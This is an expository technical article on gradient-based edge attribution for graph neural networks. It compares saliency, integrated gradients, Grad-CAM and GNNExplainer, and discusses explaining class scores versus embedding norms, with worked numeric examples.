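# Gradient-based edge attribution in graph neural networks, for class scores and for embedding norms

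## Graph networks, embeddings and gradient explanations

Gradient-based edge attribution is a way of explaining the output of a graph neural network, a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of items with connections, called edges, between some of them, such as atoms joined by bonds or scientific articles linked by citations. Edge attribution scores each edge by how much the network's output depends on it. The scores come from derivatives, which neural-network software already computes during training.

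Researchers first developed gradient-based attribution to find the pixels or words that drive an image or text classifier, where the obvious number to explain is the score for the predicted class. Many graph networks output an embedding instead of a class. An embedding is a vector that represents a node or a whole graph. Because attribution needs a single number, some researchers have explained the vector's length, though it is not obvious what such an explanation means.

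### Message passing

A graph consists of items, called nodes, and the connections between them, called edges. Each node $v$ usually has a feature vector $x_v$, a list of numbers that describes it. Cora, a common test case, is a citation network of 2,708 documents with 5,429 links between them. Each document has 1,433 features that record the words in it.

A graph neural network starts from these features and revises every node's vector in rounds, or layers. In each layer a node collects the current vectors of its neighbours (the "messages"), merges them into one vector, and combines the result with its own. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write the general layer as

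$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big), \qquad h_v^{(0)} = x_v,$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$. One layer brings in the features of direct neighbours, two layers those of the neighbours' neighbours, and so on outwards by one step per layer.

Architectures differ mostly in how they aggregate, and two of them matter for what follows. The graph convolutional network comes from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Its layer is a sum in which the degrees of the two nodes scale each message:

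$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\, W^{(k)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big).$$

Here $W^{(k)}$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The node counts as one of its own neighbours, so $d_v$ is the number of other neighbours plus one. If a node has two other neighbours, then $d_v = 3$. A neighbour that also has $d_u = 3$ gets the factor 1/3, while a hub with $d_u = 27$ gets 1/9. Edges to hubs therefore get a smaller factor, whatever the network has learned. Xu and colleagues describe this layer as taking a plain mean over the neighbourhood, which is exact only where all the degrees involved are equal.

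Xu and colleagues proposed the second architecture, the graph isomorphism network, themselves. It adds up the neighbours without any scaling and passes the total through a small ordinary neural network (a multi-layer perceptron, MLP):

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big(\big(1+\epsilon^{(k)}\big)\, h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big).$$

The number $\epsilon$, fixed or learned, sets how much the node's own vector counts. The neighbours' vectors are summed because a sum can preserve more information than a mean or a maximum. Suppose one node has a carbon and an oxygen atom as neighbours and another has two of each. A mean keeps only the proportions and a maximum only the kinds present, so both give the same result for the two nodes, while the sum is twice as large for the second. Xu and colleagues proved that, for features from a countable set and neighbourhoods of bounded size,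 a sum of suitably transformed vectors can tell any two different neighbourhoods apart. However, the sum grows with the number of neighbours, which matters when the size of a vector is treated as meaningful.

### Classifiers and encoders

After the last layer, each node $v$ has a final vector $z_v$, called its embedding. To make a prediction about a whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic, the network pools the node embeddings into one vector by taking their sum, mean or maximum. Each of these operations loses the same kind of information here as it does inside a layer. For example, mean pooling gives the same vector for a graph as for two separate copies of it.

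The next step depends on how the network is trained. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) describes end-to-end classifiers, in which another small network turns each node's embedding, or the pooled embedding, into a prediction, and all the parts are trained together on labelled examples. Kipf and Welling's classifier is simpler. It has two graph convolutional layers, the second of which directly outputs one score per class, followed by a softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. They trained it on Cora with 20 labelled documents per class, and it classified 81.5% of the test documents correctly. Its output has seven coordinates, one for each named class. "Class score" covers both the number before the softmax (the logit) and the probability after it.

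The other setting is an encoder that learns without labels. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) gives link prediction and clustering as typical training tasks. The network learns embeddings that reveal which pairs of nodes share an edge, or which nodes belong together. People then use the embeddings for other tasks. *Toward Enhanced Robustness in Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning* (2022) denotes the encoder by $e$, which maps a node's surroundings to a vector $z$, and uses a separate function $f$ to map $z$ to a class label. Explaining $e$ is awkward because $f$ may not exist yet, or there may be several.

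Embeddings can be informative even without labels or training. Kipf and Welling ran a three-layer network with random weights on Zachary's karate club, a social network of 34 people, and had it output two numbers per person. Plotted as points, these embeddings were comparable to those from DeepWalk, a method that learns embeddings from random walks on the graph. The information in such a plot is in which members are near each other, since a single coordinate has no particular meaning by itself.

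### Three gradient methods for images and text

The oldest of the three methods is saliency, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to image classifiers. For an image $x$ and a class $c$ with score $S_c$, the saliency of input value $i$ is

$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Near the given image, the score is roughly a linear function of the pixel values, with the derivatives as its coefficients. A large derivative therefore marks a pixel value where a small change would change the score a lot. A colour pixel has three values, so it has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest magnitude. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network.

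They used the class score before the softmax. In a companion experiment, they generated images typical of a class by maximising its score. Maximising the probability had worked poorly, because a probability also rises when the scores of the other classes fall. So even a classifier offers a choice of target, the number that the attribution explains, and this choice can change the result.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on an inner layer instead of the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. With $A^k_p$ for the value of map $k$ at position $p$, $P$ for the number of positions and $y^c$ for the class score, the heat at position $p$ is

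$$L^c_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_p\Big), \qquad \alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{q} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_q}.$$

Each map is weighted by how strongly, on average, the class score responds to it. The ReLU discards negative totals because such regions probably belong to other classes. Localisation was worse without the ReLU. The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells for the VGG network).

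Both methods take derivatives at the input as it stands, and this can go badly wrong where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so saliency gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The attribution of input $i$ is

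$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

Integrated gradients averages the derivative along the straight line from baseline to input, so a rise anywhere on the line contributes to the attribution. In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope of 1/2 by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals $f(2) - f(0)$. In general, the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5%, and they advise checking the total against the difference in outputs.

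A text network represents each word by a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, so the gradient yields several hundred derivatives per word. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) displayed the absolute values of these derivatives as a heat map, with a row per word. For "I hate the movie", the row for "hate" had high values. But the individual dimensions of a word vector have no readable meaning, as *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) points out, and researchers usually combine each word's derivatives into one score. This score can be the length of the gradient vector, the average of its components, or its dot product with the word vector, which is called gradient times input.

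The choice matters more than one might expect. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial tokens in three text datasets so that the tokens alone determined the label, then trained classifiers on a mixture of original and planted examples. These classifiers got almost every planted example right, while classifiers without that training scored 50%, which left little doubt that the trained ones relied on the planted tokens. The researchers then measured each method's precision, the share of the planted tokens it ranked at the top, for BERT (a pretrained transformer) and an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads a text word by word).

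| Score for a word with vector $e$ and gradient $g$ | Can be negative? | Precision, BERT | Precision, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of $g$ | no | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Mean of the components of $g$ | yes | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Dot product of $g$ and $e$ | yes | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |

The ranges run over nine combinations of dataset and planted pattern, each from a single training run. On BERT the length wins easily. On the LSTM the dot product does better in most cases, so there is no reduction that one could recommend for all networks. The length also has a built-in limitation, which *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) illustrates: it is never negative, so it cannot separate words that support a prediction from words that count against it. (This is the length of a gradient. The norm of an embedding, which plays a large part in explaining graph encoders, is the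 length of the network's output.)

A more basic objection is that gradients measure sensitivity, and an input can be important without the output being locally sensitive to it. Li and colleagues gave a simple recurrent network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Saliency fell almost entirely on the second clause, yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, so it must have been using the first. Kakkad and colleagues make the same objection to gradient methods on graphs.

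### From pixels to edges, and from classes to embeddings

Applying these methods to graph encoders involves two changes, the first of which is to the input. Unlike a pixel's brightness, an edge's presence has no intermediate values, so one cannot differentiate with respect to it.

Sundararajan and colleagues avoided the difficulty in an early application to molecules, because their network took a feature vector for every pair of atoms, which included the type of bond. These features were ordinary numbers, so the baseline could set them all to zero. For one molecule, bonded pairs accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%. The two layers above, however, use the edges only as a list that determines which terms enter the sum. The standard solution is to multiply each message by an edge weight that can vary between 0 and 1, and to differentiate with respect to that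 weight. Each edge then has a single weight, so there is no need to collapse hundreds of derivatives into one score.

The second change, in the target, is harder to deal with. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) compares two cases. In one, a model for prostate cancer outputs the probability of death with treatment and the probability without it. A doctor can ask which inputs drive either probability, or the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment. In the other, a model maps patients to points in a plane for clustering, with coordinates $h_1$ and $h_2$. The attribution formulas work just as well on $h_1$ as on a probability of death, but nobody knows what $h_1$ represents, so nobody knows what the attributions would explain.

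Besides lacking names, the coordinates of an embedding can depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Suppose an encoder puts a node at $z = (3, 4)$. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points at the node, its coordinates become $(5, 0)$. Every distance and angle between embeddings stays the same, and a linear classifier trained on the new coordinates can make the same predictions as before. But the new first coordinate is $0.6\,z_1 + 0.8\,z_2$, so its gradient mixes the two old gradients and may rank the edges quite differently. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that an explanation of an embedding should stay the same under such rotations, which an explanation of one coordinate does not. Some encoders do single out their axes, for instance by ending in a ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately. That makes the axes less arbitrary, but we still don't know what they represent.

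Researchers have sometimes used labels to choose which output to explain. Simonyan and colleagues remark that they knew which output to explain in their classifier, whereas earlier researchers with an unsupervised network had needed a separate set of annotated images to find the neuron that responded to a given class. On graphs, the problem went largely unexamined for some years. In *Towards Explanation for Unsupervised Graph-Level Representation Learning*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) described existing explanation methods as confined to supervised settings. In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs*, Daza (2024) found that nobody had yet addressed why two node embeddings are similar. In their survey, Kakkad and colleagues allow for embeddings from unsupervised training but define the explanation problem for supervised tasks only.

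The methods do not require a class. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the score in Grad-CAM can be any differentiable activation, and the same is true of the other two methods. Applying them to an encoder therefore only requires a single number, computed from the whole embedding, that is worth explaining. The embedding's norm is the simplest candidate, but it ignores direction, so $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$ both have norm 5.

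## Giving each edge a weight and taking its gradient

Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that if the edges have no features, or all have the same ones, gradients give them no importance, although the presence of a connection is itself information. Edge weights remove this difficulty. With a weight $m_{uv}$ on the message from $u$ to $v$, the layer becomes

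$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\big(\{m_{uv}\, h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big).$$

With every edge weight $m_{uv}$ set to 1, the network gives the same output as before, so it needs no retraining. The edge gradient of a target $y$ is the derivative $\partial y / \partial m_{uv}$ at these weights, and one backward pass computes it for every edge. The simplest network is a single layer that sums messages into one number, $z_v = \sum_u m_{uv}\, w \cdot x_u$. The gradient of $z_v$ for the edge from $u$ is $w \cdot x_u$, which is the message from $u$.

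Some graphs already have edge weights, such as the amounts banks pay each other. For these graphs, Li and Saúde (2020), in *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification*, differentiate with respect to each edge's given weight $e$. The derivative with respect to a mask multiplying $e$ would be $e$ times theirs, so the two derivatives can rank edges differently.

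A derivative at $m = 1$ measures the effect of weakening an edge slightly, but people mostly want to know the effect of removing it. StellarGraph's *Interpreting nodes and edges with saliency maps in GCN*, a worked code example, defines a link's importance as the change in the class score when the link is removed. It warns that plain gradients may do poorly on binary edges, and uses integrated gradients, which also take gradients at fractional edge values. The difference between the derivative and the effect of removal depends partly on the network and partly on where one puts the weight.

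### Before or after degree normalisation

A graph convolutional network scales the message from $u$ to $v$ by $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$. One can multiply this factor by the edge weight $m_{uv}$ and hold the degrees fixed, which gives $m_{uv}/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$. One can also put the weight into the adjacency matrix and compute the degrees from it, so that $d_v = 1 + \sum_u m_{uv}$. *Topology-Aware Gaussian Graph Repair for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2026) defines the layer the second way, for a graph with weighted edges.

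In the second version, an edge's weight also changes the coefficients of other messages. If two connected nodes both have $d = 3$, the coefficient between them is 1/3. As $m$ grows, this coefficient grows at a rate of 1/3 if the weight is applied after normalisation, but only 2/9 if it is applied before, because the degrees grow too. Applying the weight before normalisation also makes the coefficient of $v$'s own vector fall at a rate of 1/9, and that of another neighbour with $d = 3$ fall at a rate of 1/18.

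Whether the weights are applied before or after normalisation can change the sign of an edge's score. Suppose a node takes the mean of two neighbours with values 2 and 4, so that the output is 3. With weights applied after normalisation, the edge gradients are 1 and 2. With weights applied before it, they are −0.5 and +0.5, since strengthening the first edge pulls the mean down towards 2. Deleting the first edge raises the output from 3 to 4, which is consistent with its negative gradient in the second case. The gradients in the first case measure what each message contributed to the sum, given the coefficients that the network used. Both measures are reasonable, but anyone reporting edge gradients for such a network has to say which they computed. Li and Saúde want a mask on message-filtering weights to affect the normalisation as well.

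### Layers, directions and absent edges

A two-layer network uses each edge twice, and an undirected edge carries messages both ways, so a single edge could have four weights. For example, suppose each node in the path a – b – c starts with the value 1, and every layer adds the values of a node's neighbours to its own. After one layer the values are 2, 3 and 2. After the second, node a has 2 + 3 = 5. With this value as the target, the gradients are as follows.

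| Message | Weight in layer 1 | Weight in layer 2 | One weight for both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| b → a | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| a → b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c → b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b → c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient for a weight shared between layers is the sum of the layer gradients, and for a weight shared between directions it is the sum of two rows. With one weight per undirected edge, a – b therefore scores 5 and b – c scores 1. But deleting a – b lowers node a's value by only 4, to 1. The score differs from the drop because a's own value travels to b and back, crossing the edge twice. The target is $1 + 3m + m^2$, where $m$ is the shared weight of a – b, so it is not linear in $m$ even though the network contains no non-linear function.

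The nearer edge's higher score in the example reflects a general tendency. In *Network Design through Graph Neural Networks*, Loveland and Caceres (2023) derived the gradient for a two-layer linear network with one mask shared by both layers. An edge at the target node appears in more terms than an edge one step further out, and the gradient for the edge at the target includes a sum over the neighbour's other neighbours. Gradients therefore tend to be high for edges near the target and for edges that lead to neighbours with many connections, especially connections to nodes of the same class.

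Loveland and Caceres also trained masks for networks that had to recognise small grids or cycles attached to a tree. With a graph convolutional network, edges closer to the target node got higher mask scores. The effect was weaker with GCNII, a variant designed to keep the vectors of different nodes distinct. They call this a bias. The scores may still describe the network correctly, because its output does respond more to nearer edges. The bias becomes a problem when someone uses the scores as evidence about which edges belong to the grid.

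Pairs of nodes without an edge have weight 0, and the derivative there describes how the output starts to change as an edge is added. In the three-node path, the absent edge a – c has a gradient of 3, larger than that of the existing edge b – c, although no message passes along it. Differentiating with respect to the whole adjacency matrix also gives gradients for absent edges. StellarGraph's code needs this dense matrix, which for Cora has 2,708 rows and columns, or over seven million entries, but only 210 entries of its result are non-zero, all within two steps of the document in question. Integrated gradients assign 0 to an edge that is 0 in both the input and the baseline. With plain gradients, one has to discard the absent edges before ranking, unless the aim is to find new edges that would change the output.

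### Signed, absolute, squared and positive-only scores

The gradient $g$ of an edge is a single number, but there is still a choice about its sign.

| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| $g$ | Would strengthening the edge raise the target or lower it? |
| $\lvert g \rvert$ | How strongly does the target respond, in either direction? |
| $g^2$ | The same, with large responses exaggerated |
| $\max(g, 0)$ | Which edges raise the target, and by how much? |

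Squaring the gradients gives the same ranking as taking their absolute values, but an edge with three times the gradient of another then looks nine times as important. Discarding negative values changes the ranking. With gradients of 0.5, −0.9 and 0, the absolute score ranks the second edge first, while the positive-only score gives it the same score as the third, which has no effect.

Li and Saúde use the positive-only version,

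$$g_{vu} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial \hat{y}_u^c}{\partial e_{vu}}\right),$$

where $\hat{y}_u^c$ is node $u$'s score for its correct class before the softmax. They divide by the largest value, so that the scores lie between 0 and 1, and keep the top $k$ edges. They call the method guided gradient salience, after guided backpropagation, but the formula isn't quite the same thing. Guided backpropagation clips negative gradients throughout the backward pass, whereas the formula clips only the final derivative. Suppose an edge suppresses a unit that in turn suppresses the class score. Its gradient is positive, so Li and Saúde's score keeps it. Guided backpropagation loses it, because the gradient at the intermediate unit is negative.

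Baldassarre and Azizpour compared the squared gradient with guided backpropagation in one of the first studies of gradient explanations on graphs. In their toy problem, nodes are people who may be sick or immune, and a sick person infects a neighbour unless the neighbour is immune or the contact is only "virtual". A one-layer network had to predict everyone's state after one step. Because the edges had features, the researchers could differentiate with respect to the "virtual" feature and needed no edge weights.

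The methods found the relevant nodes and edges but weighted them oddly. For one newly infected node, the squared gradient put much of the importance on the node itself, because the prediction would have been higher had the node been sicker at the start. Guided backpropagation correctly identified the sick neighbour but gave very little importance to the edge between them. For an immune node with sick neighbours, the true reason for the prediction is the immunity, which has a negative gradient. The signed gradient showed this, while guided backpropagation missed the immunity and highlighted a sick neighbour. Positive-only edge scores similarly miss edges that lower the target output. In their appendix, Baldassarre and Azizpour showed signed gradients instead of squared ones because the sign added useful context.

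They also found that the way a network aggregates messages limits what any gradient can show. A maximum passes the gradient back to only one of its inputs, so when a node had two sick neighbours, the explanations identified only one of them if the network used max aggregation, but both if it used sum aggregation. The sum network was a less reliable predictor, however, and misclassified an immune node surrounded by sick ones. All of these findings come from inspecting individual cases, without a measured score. From those cases, they preferred layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that splits the output into contributions, because its explanations were closer to how a person would describe the infection.

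### GNNExplainer and the signs of the gradients

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, rejected gradients for graphs altogether. They argued that with discrete inputs such as adjacency matrices, a gradient can be very large but only over a very small interval, so its value at one point may mislead. Their method, also called GNNExplainer, learns a mask instead. Every edge gets a parameter, which a sigmoid function turns into a weight between 0 and 1. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters so that the network, run on the weighted graph, gives as high a probability as possible to the class it originally predicted:

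$$\min_M\ -\log P\big(Y = y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big).$$

$A$ is the adjacency matrix, $X$ the node features, $M$ the parameters, $\sigma$ the sigmoid and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry. Multiplying by $A$ keeps absent edges at zero. One penalty limits the total size of the mask, and another, on its entropy, pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. A threshold then removes the edges with low weights. Ying and colleagues derive the objective from mutual information (how much the chosen subgraph reveals about the prediction), and the formula above is an efficiently computable version of it.

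The GNNExplainer paper compares its method with alternatives that include scoring edges by the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the adjacency matrix and scoring them by attention weights. On synthetic graphs with known motifs, GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate than the alternatives on average, and up to 43.0% more accurate on the hardest dataset.

But the edge gradients also drive the training of the mask. In *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, He, Rafiey, Mishne and Wang (2025) ask when the learned mask adds anything to the signs of these gradients. They analyse a network that sums messages, has no bias terms and outputs one number $z_v$, whose sigmoid is the probability of the positive class. They count each undirected edge as two directed ones. Suppose the network predicts the positive class.

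With a single linear layer, $z_v$ is a sum with one term per edge, and each term equals that edge's gradient. Keeping every edge with a positive term and dropping every edge with a negative one maximizes the probability, so GNNExplainer's ideal mask is 1 where the gradient is positive and 0 where it is negative. Edges with gradients of 0.1 and 10 therefore both get a weight of 1.

With more layers, an edge's gradient can change as its weight changes. He and colleagues prove that if the gradient stays positive for every weight from 0 to 1, the best weight is 1, and if it stays negative, the best weight is 0. This follows because $z_v$ then only rises or only falls with the weight. However, the proof treats one edge at a time with the others fixed, while GNNExplainer adjusts all of them together. GNNExplainer's penalties mostly reinforce the pattern. The size penalty constantly pulls weights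 towards 0, which also removes edges that have no effect. The entropy penalty has no effect on average at the initial weight of one half, and then pushes further in the direction of the first step.

To test this, they built a mask called Positive Gradients, which is 1 for edges with a positive gradient and 0 for the rest, and measured its cosine similarity to GNNExplainer's mask. In the first experiment, a one-layer linear network learned to predict whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. The graphs had 2,000 nodes, of which 10 were red, 10 were blue and the rest were grey. The similarity was 0.998. The researchers had kept this experiment close to the theoretical case by switching off the entropy penalty and ignoring gradients below 0.001, the strength of the size penalty.

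In the same experiment, when the prediction is red, edges to blue neighbours count against it and edges to grey ones are irrelevant, but GNNExplainer gives both a weight of zero. The signed gradients distinguish them. GNNExplainer can also distinguish them if it is run again for the opposite class and the second mask is subtracted from the first. The result had a similarity of 0.974 to the raw edge gradients.

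In a harder task, a four-layer network with ReLUs had to predict how many steps a node is from the nearest infected one. The cosine similarity between the GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients masks was 0.847, but masks without negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity anyway. In a large graph, a mask of random numbers between 0 and 1 has a similarity of about 0.87 to a mask of all ones. The 0.847 therefore means little without the comparisons to random and full masks, which He et al. also included.

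On real data, they trained graph convolutional networks, graph isomorphism networks and graph attention networks (which learn how much weight to give each neighbour), with one to five layers, on eight datasets. For one Cora document and a two-layer graph convolutional network, the similarity was 0.957. They also checked the condition in their proof by lowering each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recording whether its gradient changed sign. The sign changed for only a small percentage of edges in node classification, with slightly more in deeper networks, but for almost all edges in graph classification.

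So the theorem covers most edges in the node classifiers and hardly any in the graph classifiers. GNNExplainer's masks also resembled Positive Gradients in the graph classifiers, which He and colleagues attributed to the preference for sparse masks. They did not isolate why the signs flip. Layer normalisation in the graph classifiers may be part of the reason, because it rescales each vector and so makes the effect of one edge depend on the others.

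### When the gradient equals the effect of removal

He and colleagues' second result concerns separate weights for each layer. In a linear network, the target is linear in the weights of any one layer if the other layers stay fixed. The gradient for an edge from $i$ to $j$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial m_{ij}^{(\ell)}} = \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial h_j^{(\ell)}}\, W^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell-1)},$$

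where $h_i^{(\ell-1)}$ is node $i$'s vector before the layer and $W^{(\ell)}$ is the layer's matrix. The last factor is what arrives at $i$, the matrix is what the layer does to it on the way to $j$, and the first factor is how much the target depends on $j$ from there on. This gradient equals the change in the target on removing the edge from that layer alone. In the three-node path, removing the message b → a from layer 2 lowers the target from 5 to 2, a drop of 3, which is its gradient in the table. Removing several edges from one layer changes the target by the sum of their gradients. All the gradients in a layer add up to the output, provided one includes the messages that nodes send to themselves.

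Non-linear functions break the equivalence. Suppose two edges feed a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2m_1 - m_2)$, with $m_1 = m_2 = 1$ when both edges are present. The unit then outputs 1, and the gradient for the first edge is 2. But removing that edge lowers the output by only 1, because the ReLU outputs 0 for negative inputs. If the unit instead computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(m_1 - 2m_2)$, it outputs 0 and both gradients are 0, although removing the second edge would raise the output to 1. The gradient is also 0 for any other edge that acts only through an inactive unit.

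Degree normalisation has a similar effect when the weight is applied before it. In the earlier example with the mean of 2 and 4, the gradient for the first edge was −0.5, whereas including the edge changes the output by −1. This network has one layer and no ReLU, but dividing by the total weight is non-linear. The theorem assumes sum aggregation, which avoids the problem.

To extend the result to ReLU networks, He and colleagues assume that every unit is active independently and with the same probability. The network then behaves, on average, like a linear one with its output scaled down. This assumption is unrealistic because units that receive the same messages tend to switch on together, and an average over random patterns of activity is weak evidence about a particular edge in a particular graph. The experiments are better evidence. On the infection task, layerwise gradients were very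 similar to the effects of removing edges in all four layers, despite the ReLUs, and He and colleagues report the same pattern for the three architectures on real data.

Separate weights also let us trace information through the network, because the derivatives along a path multiply. He et al. used this to look for the route an infection takes to a node. For nodes with exactly one shortest route, the highest-scoring path was the true one in 99.07% of cases, compared with 91.12% for an earlier method that approximates the path scores. A single weight per edge can't be used to trace these routes, because its gradient sums the edge's effects over all the layers.

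## Grad-CAM for nodes and edges

In an image network, Grad-CAM scores positions in the feature maps. In a graph network, nodes replace positions and the coordinates of the node vectors replace feature maps, so Grad-CAM scores nodes. To score edges, researchers had to add a step or use another formula, and they mostly still called the method Grad-CAM.

### Averaging gradients over the nodes

Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted Grad-CAM to graphs. Take a layer in which node $n$ has the vector $h_n$, and call its coordinates $h_{n,k}$ channels. With $N$ nodes and a class score $y$, the score of node $n$ is

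$$s_n = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k h_{n,k}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{j,k}}.$$

The number $\alpha_k$ measures how much increasing channel $k$ raises the class score, on average over the graph. A node scores highly if it has large values in channels that raise the class score. Here too, $y$ can be an embedding's norm instead of a class score.

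For example, suppose a network with two channels runs on the path a – b – c. It pools by taking each channel's maximum over the nodes, and computes $y$ as 3 times the first maximum minus 3 times the second. The maxima are 4, from node a, and 2, from node c, so $y = 6$.

| Node | Vector | Gradient of $y$ | Before the ReLU | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (4, 1) | (3, 0) | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3 |
| b | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 |
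| c | (1, 2) | (0, −3) | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |

The first channel's gradients are 3, 0 and 0, so $\alpha_1 = 1$. The second channel's are 0, 0 and −3, so $\alpha_2 = -1$. Node b scores as high as node a, although a small change to b's vector would not affect $y$. Its score is high because it has a large value in the first channel, which increases $y$ only at node a. Multiplying each node's vector by its own gradient, without averaging, would give scores of 12, 0 and −6.

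With mean or sum pooling, every node's final vector affects $y$ in the same way, so the gradient is the same at every node and averaging changes nothing. Pope and colleagues used a network of this type, with three graph convolutional layers, mean pooling, and class scores that were weighted sums of the pooled channels. At the last layer of such a network, Grad-CAM gives the same map, up to a constant factor, as class activation mapping (CAM), an older method that uses the classifier's weights in place of $\alpha$. The node scores before the ReLU add up to $y$, so each one is the node's share of the class score. At earlier layers the gradients differ between nodes, partly because a node with many neighbours passes its vector to more nodes.

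Pope and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on five two-class tasks. Two used scene graphs, whose nodes are objects in a photograph, and three used molecules. Their measures included contrastivity, the percentage of highlighted nodes that appear in the map for only one of the two classes, and fidelity, the drop in accuracy after hiding every node that scored above 0.01. On every task, contrastivity was at least 99.99% for Grad-CAM and below 1% for node saliency. Saliency had higher fidelity on every task, with drops of 0.19 to 0.53, compared with 0.11 to 0.36 for Grad-CAM. They recommended Grad-CAM for graphs of moderate size, because a class-specific explanation has to differ between classes.

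Contrastivity and fidelity both have problems in this setup. When a softmax classifier has only two classes, each training step moves their weights by equal amounts in opposite directions, so a node that counts for one class usually counts against the other. The ReLU then removes that node from one of the maps, which makes high contrastivity almost automatic. The fidelity figures favour saliency because, on the molecules, it highlighted over 99% of the atoms for both classes, and hiding them erased nearly the whole molecule. Grad-CAM's two maps divided the atoms between them, so hiding one map's atoms left the others in place.

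Pope and colleagues also averaged the node scores from all three layers, which reduced contrastivity to between 29% and 60%. Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, used this layer-averaged version on graphs of breast tissue, with cell nuclei as nodes. They did not score edges because pathologists judge cells, and the edges came only from a distance rule that linked each nucleus to at most its five nearest neighbours within 50 pixels. For the same reason, they used a version of GNNExplainer that masks nodes. They also adapted Grad-CAM++, which replaces the plain average in $\alpha_k$ with a weighted one and uses higher derivatives to set each node's weight.

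Other researchers leave out the averaging. *DS-GCNs* (2020), which classifies brain graphs to detect Alzheimer's disease, multiplies node features by the gradients at the same nodes and calls the result Grad-CAM. Longa and colleagues' formula for GradCAM has no average over nodes either. In a graph classifier, the omission doesn't affect the ranking at the last layer with mean or sum pooling, but it does with maximum pooling, as in the example of node b.

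### Adding up the endpoints

A simple way to get from nodes to edges is to combine the scores of each edge's two endpoints. Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki (2021), in *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks by Extending Explainability Methods*, reasoned that an undirected edge carries a message from each endpoint to the other, so its importance should be the sum of the importance of the two messages. If node $u$ sends the message $W h_u$, the score of the edge between $u$ and $v$ is

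$$s_{uv} = \alpha \cdot W h_u + \alpha \cdot W h_v,$$

where $\alpha$ is again the gradient of $y$ averaged over the nodes, this time with respect to the messages. There is no ReLU, so an edge can have a negative score. The formula gives a separate score for each layer, and Kasanishi and colleagues do not specify which layer they used or how they combined them.

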